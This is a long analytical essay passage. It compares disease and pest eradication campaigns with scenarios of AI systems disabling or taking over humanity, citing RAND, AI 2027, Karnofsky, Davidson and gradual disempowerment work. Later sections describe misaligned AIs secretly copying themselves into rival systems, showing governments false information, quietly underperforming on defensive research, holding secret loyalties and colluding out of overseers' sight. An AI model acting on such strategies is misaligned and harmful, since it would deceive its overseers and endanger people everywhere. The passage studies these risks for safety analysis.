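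The formula for the herd immunity threshold assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But unvaccinated people tend to live near each other, so a disease can persist among them even when national vaccination coverage is well above the threshold.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. According to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, smallpox is the only human disease that a campaign has eradicated. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* attributes this success to a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity, the absence of any animal host, and symptoms that made cases easy to identify. Governments also strongly wanted to eliminate the disease.

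Smallpox had no center, but a chain of infection ended unless each patient infected someone else within a few weeks. In late 1966, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues were short of vaccine during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria. They used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases, then vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreak ended within months, although fewer than half the people in the region had been vaccinated. This method, *ring vaccination*, let searchers get ahead of the virus because smallpox spread fairly slowly and the vaccine could still protect someone a few days after exposure. In parts of India, mass vaccination alone had failed to stop smallpox even where coverage was high.

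Ring vaccination depends on finding nearly every case. In India, tens of thousands of health workers went from house to house, and the campaign paid rewards for reports of new cases. In 1978, after the campaign had ended, smallpox killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. Dowdle distinguishes eradication from *extinction*, in which the pathogen no longer exists even in laboratories. Smallpox is not extinct, since two laboratories still hold samples.

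In many outbreaks, rinderpest killed most of the cattle it infected. PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) calls the eradication of rinderpest probably the most remarkable success of recent efforts against invasive species and pathogens. As with smallpox, one vaccine gave lasting immunity. Buffalo and other wild animals also caught the virus but could not keep it circulating for long without cattle, so vaccinating cattle was enough.

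Between 1962 and 1976, an earlier mass vaccination campaign nearly eliminated rinderpest from Africa. The virus persisted in a few remote areas, and after governments relaxed their efforts, it spread across much of the continent again in the early 1980s. The later campaign succeeded partly because its vaccine stayed effective for weeks without refrigeration, so herders and local animal health workers could carry it to those remote areas. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

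### Malaria: a campaign that stopped too soon

WHO's malaria program of 1955 to 1969 relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes as they rest after biting. The program helped eliminate malaria from much of Europe and several countries elsewhere, but it largely left out tropical Africa, where transmission was most intense. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, and in some regions the parasite became resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. Resistance can arise without a plan because a large and varied population may already include a few individuals that an attack does not harm, and their offspring inherit the advantage.

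Sri Lanka's campaign against malaria is the best-known example of an attack that stopped too early. The country had almost three million cases in 1946 and recorded only 17 in 1963. The government then cut back spraying and surveillance, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases a year. If the figure of 17 was complete, cases had doubled about every five months. A disease can therefore return on a large scale within a few years, even after a campaign has eliminated more than 99.99% of cases.

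A failed eradication campaign can still succeed later. Sri Lanka resumed its campaign, had its last local case of malaria in 2012, and has been officially free of the disease since 2016.

An early campaign to eradicate yellow fever failed for a different reason. It attacked the mosquitoes that spread the disease in cities, but in the 1930s researchers learned that the virus also circulates among monkeys in forests. The campaign could not reach every infected host, however well it did in the cities.

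### The last cases of polio and Guinea worm

Polio and Guinea worm have been close to eradication for years. The latest counts compare with earlier ones as follows:

| Infection | Before the campaign | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild polio, paralyzed people | About 350,000 in 1988 | 52 | At least 53 by November 30 |
| Guinea worm in people | About 3.5 million in 1986 | 10 | 1 from January to May |
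| Guinea worm in animals | Unknown | 683, provisionally | No complete count |

The polio campaign has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus (*Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*). The third still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by October 23, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had about 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, 31 in 2025, and 11 in 2026 by the end of November (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026; Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

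These numbers leave out most infections. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 53 cases suggest roughly 10,000 infected people, nearly all of whom can pass on the virus without knowing they have it. This makes ring vaccination much harder, because the virus has usually spread elsewhere by the time a child is paralyzed. Health workers test sewage to find it earlier.

The oral polio vaccine, the campaign's main tool, can also cause new infections. It contains a weakened live virus that can circulate where too few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyze. In 2020, vaccine-derived viruses paralyzed more than 1,000 people, compared with 140 for the wild virus.

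Human opposition has also helped the virus spread. Militants in Pakistan have killed many vaccinators and the police who guard them, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan. The CIA added to distrust of vaccination when it used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. Afghan authorities attribute the latest rise to refugees returning from Pakistan. Refugees may have brought the virus to some districts, but it can spread there only if too many children are unprotected. In October, Pakistan's polio program said that transmission had declined nationally since 2025 but persisted in one province, although its campaigns had vaccinated more than 45 million children several times (Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026)).

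Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking water containing infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a meter long emerges through the skin, and if the person puts the sore in water, the worm releases larvae. There is no vaccine or medicine. Campaigners filter drinking water, treat ponds, and keep infected people away from water until the worm is out. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that these measures have cut human cases by more than 99.99%.

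The Guinea worm campaign began on the assumption that the worm needed human hosts. But dogs and other animals also carry it, and *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* describes their infections as a major difficulty since 2012. The Carter Center's country figures for 2025 add up to 683 infected animals, 445 of them in Cameroon. WHO declared Cameroon free of the worm in 2007 but reversed that decision in April 2026.

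The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports 88 infected animals in Cameroon from January to April 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. The decline may be partly real and partly due to missed infections, since genetic studies show that every affected country misses some. In Moyen-Chari, a province of Chad, animal infections fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025 but had risen to 32 by November 2026, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026).

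The effort per case has become enormous. In 2025, national programs investigated over a million reports of possible Guinea worm, or about 1,400 for every infection they confirmed. After an Ethiopian man fell ill in January 2026, a team visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people and checked more than 1,100 dogs and cats, but found no other infection. The team still does not know where he was infected, though he often drank from forest ponds that baboons also used.

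### Rats, mice and the search for survivors

Islands have a natural barrier against pests returning. PestSmart counts at least 1,300 attempts to eradicate vertebrates from islands and dates the first success to 1857, when Australians removed the goats from Norfolk Island. In a later review, published in 2022, Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and found that 88% of the attempts succeeded.

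That rate overstates how easy eradication is, because managers choose islands where they expect to succeed. On the mainland they can seldom keep new animals out, and Bomford and O'Brien wrote that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent. Results are also worse for smaller organisms. In 2012, Pluess and colleagues reviewed 173 campaigns against insects and other invertebrates, plants, and plant diseases, and found that about half had succeeded. In 2014, Tobin and colleagues compiled 672 programs against insects and their relatives, and found that success depended on how large the infested area was and how easily people could detect the species.

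One of the largest successful eradication campaigns took place on South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic. Rats that had arrived on ships ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned bait over about 1,000 square kilometers. Glaciers divided the rats' territory into separate areas, so the team could clear one area without rats moving in from the next. The team then waited two years before searching with dogs and thousands of detection devices, and declared the island free of rats in 2018.

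On Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, a similar operation in 2021 failed. House mice there had learned to eat seabird chicks alive. Helicopters covered the whole island with bait, and nobody saw a mouse for some months, until a camera filmed one in December. The population has since recovered. Investigators have not established exactly why some mice survived, but slugs may have eaten some of the bait, and a few mice may have eaten too little of it.

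Managers cannot easily tell whether their island is like South Georgia or Gough. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* points out that finding no survivors does not mean there are none, and that finding one reveals nothing about whether others are hiding elsewhere. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that some rats are left, and a search has an 80% chance of finding signs of them if they are there. After one search that finds nothing, the chance of survivors is still about 8%. After two such searches it is below 2%, provided the second would not miss the same rats for the same reason.

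Searching a whole island twice is expensive. Landcare Research writes that managers normally wait until any surviving rats have multiplied enough to be obvious, and then repeat the operation. This works on an island because the rats cannot use the delay to prepare for the next attack.

### The screwworm's elimination and return

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. It is vulnerable because females usually mate only once. In the 1950s the American entomologists Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland used radiation to sterilize factory-bred flies and released them in large numbers, so that most wild females would waste their only mating on sterile males. The method cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954 and the southeastern United States by 1959.

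Sterile releases work better as their target becomes rarer, as the models of regrowth suggested. Knipling illustrated this with a calculation like the following. A population of a million wild flies grows fivefold each generation if left alone. Each generation, one possible campaign releases nine million sterile flies, and another kills 90% of the wild flies.

| Generation | Wild flies left by sterile releases | Wild flies left by killing 90% |
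|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 31,250 |

Sterile flies also search for the last wild ones, which solves the problem that defeated the Gough Island operation. But by the same calculation, if the wild population starts above 2.25 million, nine million sterile flies are too few and the wild population grows. A factory with a fixed output can therefore hold back a few invaders indefinitely but fail against a larger invasion.

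The United States struggled to keep the screwworm out while Mexico still had it. In 1972, there were more than 90,000 US cases. The United States and its southern neighbors therefore pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. By the mid-2000s they had reached eastern Panama, where the land is narrow, and they kept releasing sterile flies there to stop the screwworm from coming back.

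This barrier held for almost two decades. In 2023 Panama had more than 6,500 cases, up from about 25 in a typical earlier year, and by November 2024 the fly had reached southern Mexico. Experts have blamed the movement of infested cattle, among other causes, but have not settled how much each contributed. The capacity to produce sterile flies had also shrunk. A Mexican factory that once made about 500 million a week had closed, and the remaining one could make only about 100 million.

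The current US outbreak began on June 3, 2026 (Kite, *New World screwworm in Texas*, 2026), and officials were releasing millions of sterile flies within days (Vasquez, *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas*, 2026). Cases still rose from 15 on June 22 to 128 in three states by November 12 (Kite, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, 2026). Texas had its worst week so far in early December (Texas Business Brief, *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas*, 2026). The outbreak is still tiny compared with the one in 1972, and sterile fly releases have beaten much larger ones. But screwworms can now enter along a far wider front than the strip of land in Panama.

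### Why having no center was not enough

None of these species had a center, and their dispersal made the campaigns longer and more expensive. Foege's team had to find infected villages one by one, and helicopters had to cover all the rats' territory on South Georgia. But dispersal did not decide the outcome, because smallpox and malaria were both dispersed and only smallpox was eradicated.

The successful campaigns reached the whole population, or enough of it to pass the immunity threshold, and continued after the target had become rare. They also exploited a weakness that every member shared. One vaccine worked against every strain of smallpox, and all the rats on South Georgia would eat the same bait. In terms of the earlier models, the eradicated populations had many copies but too little degeneracy. Campaigns failed or stalled when part of the population lacked the weakness, as with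 DDT-resistant mosquitoes, or lived out of reach, as with yellow fever in forest monkeys.

These successes are rare among human diseases, even though nearly every government supported the campaigns. That is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that eradication is hard. But the campaigns also had small budgets by military standards, and their organizers, unlike a hostile attacker, could not harm the people they were trying to protect.

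### How people differ from viruses and rats

Rats can learn to avoid a food that quickly makes them ill, but they cannot work out why other rats are dying or send a warning to the next island. People can do both, and they can change their behavior within days, whereas mosquitoes needed many generations to evolve resistance to DDT. People can also hide deliberately and store food. If a campaign against them paused for two years to let survivors become obvious, as the one on South Georgia did, they could use that time to prepare for the next attack.

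People can also fight back. The most effective resistance to polio eradication has come from armed groups that attack or exclude vaccinators, and a few of them have delayed the worldwide campaign for years. However, that campaign needs access to homes and the consent of parents, and an attacker who needed neither would be harder to obstruct in this way. People may also help an attacker hunt other people, as Apache scouts helped the US Army hunt other Apaches.

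In other respects people are easier targets. They are large and need a lot of food, and their fires, fields and buildings are visible from far away. An attack on all of humanity would also meet one of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions, because there would be no people elsewhere who could return.

Humans' greatest disadvantage is slow reproduction. Mice can multiply tenfold within months, but even the fastest-growing human populations have grown by only about 4% a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes nearly 60 years. By the regrowth equation, an attacker who kept removing more than 4% of people a year would eventually eliminate them, but this could take a very long time. If the population grew at its maximum rate and an attacker removed 10% of it a year, it would take almost 40 years to fall by 90%, and about 800 million people would still be alive. They would have had decades to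 learn how the attack worked, which they would not have if most people died in the first blow.

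## Humanity as a target with many centers

Humanity has about 200 governments, most with their own armed forces, and no common commander whose death would leave them all without orders. Below the governments are cities, companies, congregations and villages, many of which could organize the people around them if orders from the capital stopped. People live in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic as well as in large cities. In these respects humanity looks like the kind of distributed target that, according to the usual objection, nobody can paralyze. But most people depend on supplies from far fewer places, and more and more institutions rely on AI systems from a handful of companies.

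### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

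Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis, since even detonating all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors. The other two dangers were harder to dismiss. Pathogens could plausibly cause extinction, although an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a far more extreme change to the atmosphere might not. The researchers concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

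Dispersal therefore protects people best against weapons that destroy particular places. It helps less against something that spreads by itself, or damage to something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere. Smallpox was also dispersed, but the same vaccine worked against every strain.

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But if the 800,000 grew by 1% a year, they would need over 900 years to reach eight billion. They would also be scattered. With one survivor in 10,000, a city of a million would have about a hundred, and a village of 500 would have a 95% chance of having none. A few thousand people in communities that had escaped infection might have better prospects than a much larger number of scattered individuals.

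The RAND team also identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

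The last requirement may give humanity its best protection at present. An AI that needs people to run power stations and make computer chips would disable itself by killing them. But this protection weakens as machines take over the work, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, even unintentionally.

### Control as a lower bar

An attacker can win without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this objection to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. About one in 8,000 inhabitants died. Once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed, so surviving the first attack would not make people safe.

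The example understates the death toll of the German victory because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender. The Dutch also had a commander who could order the army to stop, although the government had escaped to London and continued the war from there with its navy and colonies. Nobody could order all of humanity to stop, so an AI would need many separate surrenders, or a way to control people who had not surrendered.

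The Observatory also objects that a very capable AI would not have to limit itself to the three dangers RAND chose, and that RAND considered each danger separately when asking whether it could kill everyone. These are fair criticisms of any claim that extinction is nearly impossible. But they do not show that an AI could succeed by some other method, and a commenter on the reply notes that RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction. The study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult, but it provides little evidence about how difficult taking control would be.

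*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes how an AI might defeat governments and armies, and predicts almost no resistance from individuals after that. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while technicians saw normal readings. In the essay's scenario, an AI secretly installs copies of itself in the systems of rival companies. Governments believe they have several independent AIs when they have only one, and they see only what it wants them to see. According to the essay, the AI would have to automate the economy before killing people, and the automation would be harder than the killing. One commenter replies that the AI would need to automate only the industries it used itself, such as mining, transport and computing.

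The essay assumes that nobody would discover the copying during the years this would take. It also leaves out the groups between a national government and an individual. The Mapuche resisted Spain for centuries through family groups and elected war leaders. But dispersed groups usually struggle to follow a long plan or to make everyone change course. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim that resistance would be too fragmented to win back control than as a claim that people would not resist, which is weak.

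Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for research on AI risk, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI attacker would not need to be smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces by over a hundred to one. They could then earn money, buy more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

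These figures assume that the first such system arrives in about 2036, and they depend heavily on how much more computing power it takes to train the system than to run it. Even by Karnofsky's estimate, the copies would need ten to twenty times as much computing power to match the human workforce. A more important limitation is that he assumes the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that if they did, having many governments and companies would offer little protection, because the AIs working for all of them would be on the same side.

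### What comes from only a few places

Humanity has fewer centers in its supplies than in its politics.

| System | Dispersed part | Concentrated part |
|---|---|---|
| Food | More than 500 million farms | A few countries export most of the grain that crosses borders |
| Fertilizer | Manure, compost and crops that add nitrogen to the soil | Factories that make nitrogen fertilizer, and mines in a few countries |
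| Fuel | Wood and small solar or wind systems | Large oil and gas fields, refineries and shipping routes |
| Finance | Cash and local credit | A few currencies and shared payment networks |
| Computing | Billions of phones and computers | A few makers of advanced chips and owners of large data centers |

These systems also differ in how quickly people would notice a loss. Payments and computing can stop within seconds. Most countries store enough fuel for weeks or months, and a fertilizer shortage may not reduce the food supply until the next harvest. People would have time to adapt to the slower losses if they could still communicate and move supplies.

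*Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) models how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if industry stopped worldwide. The simulated yields fell by 10% to 30% in the first year and by 34% to 43% once farmers had used up their stocks of fertilizer, fuel and other supplies. A later version of the research, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimates the eventual loss at about 35% to 48%, with maize and wheat the worst affected. Yields could fall by 75% or more in places with highly industrialized farming. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrialization, was a 60% loss overall.

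A 48% fall in grain yields would not necessarily leave people with 48% less to eat, because about a third of the world's grain now feeds animals and people could eat much of it instead. But without fuel and working payment systems, a good harvest in one region might not reach a city in another, and most countries would probably also lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. An interviewee in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* says that farming is not "a command-and-control sector" and that farm households respond to economic incentives. This is a reason to expect adaptation, though farmers who cannot sell their crops or buy seed have less incentive to grow a surplus.

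Mörsdorf expects Africa to suffer less than industrialized regions because its farmers use less fertilizer and machinery. The people most likely to keep feeding themselves may therefore live far from most of the world's data centers, weapons factories and AI researchers. Their survival would protect the species, but they might have few ways to fight an AI.

Industry could also replace farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines making food from microbes or by chemical synthesis. Feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of US natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. It suggests that some countries may already be close to being able to survive almost any agricultural disaster if modern industry remains intact. Countries would still have to build most of the factories, and stored food might run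 out before they finished.

Farms can produce some food without industry, and industry could eventually produce food without farms. Biologists call this kind of overlap degeneracy. It makes starvation less likely after a single kind of disaster, but it protects much less against an attacker who can damage both farms and industry.

### Local defenses

In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems kill nearly everyone by 2030. The American and Chinese systems are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they combine into a single AI called Consensus-1. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the attacker becomes vastly more capable while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He found this inconsistent with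 a world that has already cured cancer and aging.

Buterin illustrates the point with airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would reduce it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would infect only about 0.8 others and the disease would die out. But Buterin's full estimate is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and with a tenfold reduction each case would still infect 1.5 others. The measures would also have to reach almost everyone.

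Buterin does not promise a clean victory for humanity. He argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has something to lose. His argument rests on three conditions:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defenses at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defense.

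He thinks governments can still choose whether to meet the first condition. They could combine local and open-source technology, or all come to depend on one supplier. For the second, he expects AI to help programmers find nearly all the serious flaws in critical software before releasing it. For the third, he recommends personal AI systems that are loyal to their users and warn them about manipulation.

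Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski answers Buterin most directly. He argues that the defenses would come from AI, and in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could produce poor versions of any defense that mattered. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve the problem, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo adds that nobody in the scenario has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody would have a loyal personal AI.

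Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, doubts that the coalition could hide such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and compare the answer with a list from human experts. If the AI kept missing excellent ideas, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that experts already disagree with AI companies about what the companies should do, and that this seldom convinces the public that the companies are malicious. Davidson's test would probably detect crude sabotage, but it might miss an AI that worked on the right projects and did them slightly worse than it could.

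Kokotajlo accepts that local defenses might prevent a quick and total victory, and suspects that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario. But he does not think those defenses would win the war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army built by the automated economies of the United States and China.

Both sides think defense is harder when one party has a large lead. Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. They disagree mainly about how likely that is. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome, while Davidson thinks it might not matter much, because building factories, weapons and other physical equipment takes years.

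### How many centers there really are

Two governments may be politically independent yet rely on the same AI to guard their networks, advise their ministers and analyze their intelligence. A rough way to measure this dependence is the formula political scientists use to count how many parties matter in a parliament. Square each provider's share, add the squares and divide one by the total. Suppose that half of the world's 200 governments rely on one provider, 30% on a second and 20% on a third. The effective number of centers is

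1/(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6

If an attacker had a 50% chance of subverting each of the three providers, independently of the others, it would have a one in eight chance of subverting all three. If 200 governments had separate systems, its chance of subverting them all would be practically zero. Subverting only the largest provider would affect a hundred governments at once.

The real number could be lower if all three models had the same flaw, as Demski fears. It would be higher if governments could quickly switch providers, run models on their own computers or do the work without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise gives reliance on shared models, infrastructure and decision-making as a reason failures may become correlated, but its analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much institutions share.

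Evidence from 2026 suggests that many companies are not ready to manage this dependence. In a Deloitte survey cited in a RAND paper on AI adoption, only one in five companies already expanding their use of AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The survey does not show how many shared a provider, so it is evidence of weak supervision but not of many companies relying on the same provider.

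After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike helped its customers recover. If a hostile AI caused a similar failure, it might also control the company that customers would normally turn to for help.

AI could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. People who seize power have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do much of this work instead. The paper warns especially about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. A secret loyalty would be particularly dangerous if several countries' armed forces used the same model, because armies that looked independent might all obey one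 person or one AI.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI, until humans can no longer meaningfully oversee operations. It suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in control, because those humans could still refuse orders. But each country would have to trust that the others were not secretly automating their forces.

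Humans could lose influence without anyone planning a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people's participation. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and about 60% of US economic output goes to labor. If AI does this work better, companies and governments that keep using people will lose to those that don't. The choices of voters and consumers may then matter less.

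Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. Norway is a partial exception, though it already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes and employs its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people cannot rely on one institution to correct another. A government might try to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to change that policy.

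*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans gradually lose power. If the disruption from AI caused serious unrest or economic collapse, AI development might slow down too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore show how humanity could lose its influence without an attack, but not that this is the likely result.

### Survival, functioning societies and resistance

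Whether humanity would be hard to disable depends on whether the aim is for people to survive, for their societies to function, or for humans to be able to organize against the AI. These outcomes can come apart:

| Situation | Do people survive? | Do societies function? | Can humans organize against the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Worldwide loss of industry | Many do | Mostly at a local level | Mostly at a local level |
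| AI defeats governments and armies | Probably most do, at first | If the AI allows it | In scattered groups |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | Less and less |

Having people in many places helps most directly with survival. To keep going, societies also need food, power and some way to settle disputes. Organizing against an AI also requires information people can trust, communications the AI does not control, and enough agreement to act together. A city under an AI's control might have reliable electricity and full shops but no way to resist, while a remote village might be free but unable to influence anything outside it.

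Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human influence. They warn that evidence for one step toward these outcomes is not evidence for the rest. For example, an AI that could disrupt the world's financial system might not be able to stop people from rebuilding it. To show that extinction would follow, someone would also have to explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere else.

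People can lose influence without a tyrant taking it from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the main role in deciding humanity's future. In this last case, people could keep their homes, jobs and local governments while AI systems made most of the important decisions, so an observer who looked only for bombed cities or dead leaders would miss the change.

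### One attacker or several

A hostile AI might also have many centers. If several companies build AIs with different goals, those AIs may compete with each other as well as with humans. Finnveden expects that misaligned AIs much more capable than humans could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson asks why they would prefer each other to a human ally. An AI that changed sides could expose the others' plans, and humans could reward it through courts and contracts they intend to keep. AIs that break the law and deceive humans have less reason to trust one another's promises.

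Suppose three equally powerful AIs plan to divide the world, so each can expect a third of it. Another commenter suggests that one of them might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in exchange for 80%. But humans would have to trust this AI to leave them the remaining 20% when it might be able to take everything. Finnveden points out that humans might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth, and he thinks humans are unlikely to offer as much as 80%. Some of these problems would also affect an alliance among AIs, especially if one expected to become much stronger than its partners.

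Copies of a single model might cooperate more easily because they could reach the same decision without exchanging messages that humans might intercept. They would therefore avoid some of the conflict between secrecy and coordination that hinders human conspiracies. But copies with different instructions or information might decide differently. Their similarity could also help the defenders, because a test that exposed one copy might expose the rest.

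AIs would also need electricity and computers, many of them in large data centers. Karnofsky accepts that if the danger became obvious early, humans could attack or shut down the sites that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need protected sites before they revealed themselves. Until then, their computing power might be a more centralized target than humanity is. To act against it, though, governments would have to agree that the threat was real and give up services their economies depended on. A government that shut down its data centers while its rivals kept theirs running could fall behind, so some might wait for others to act first.
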